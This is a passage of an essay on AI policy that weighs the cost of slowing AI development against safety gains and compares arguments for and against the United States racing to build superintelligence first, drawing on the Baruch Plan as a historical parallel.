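Slowing AI development also delays any good it would do. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would mean many more deaths.

The drawbacks of a slowdown depend on which activity slows. A cap on capabilities research does not stop people from using existing models, and it can free chips for them. In Larsen and Dean's example, when the share of chips for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The main loss would be that better models arrive later.

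A simple calculation shows roughly how much safety would justify that loss. If advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, a one-year delay would lose 2 per cent of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Someone who also counts benefits to later generations would accept one for a much smaller reduction, but a patient who expects to die next year could reasonably object to the delay.

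### Winning first and regulating afterwards

Some Americans think the safest course is to win the race and then set the rules. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that the United States must secure its chips and data centres now, or face a late-stage race in which its hardware is compromised and its laboratories may not be able to control what they build. Amodei, who holds a more moderate version of this view, wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and admit other countries that meet their standards, ideally until the whole world has joined. A coalition with a large lead could have time to be careful, and it would negotiate from a stronger position.

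Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who favor racing think superintelligence would give the first country to reach it a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack before the leader succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and a government that won would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy. An article in *Lawfare* also calls a race for AI supremacy misguided, because coming second to an unassailable military power could mean annihilation.

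The attempt to control atomic weapons is the closest historical test of the proposal to win the race first. The United States had already built the bomb when it proposed the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan's rules, which favoured the United States, and soon built its own bomb. A superintelligence might allow its owner to stop rivals from catching up in this way. If so, other countries would have to trust the winner's good intentions, with no way to hold it to its promises.

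Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is weaker if the rival does not expect superintelligence to be decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to build it first, so the United States might be able to win the race without provoking an attack. It would still have to control the system it had built, and winning the race would not help with that.
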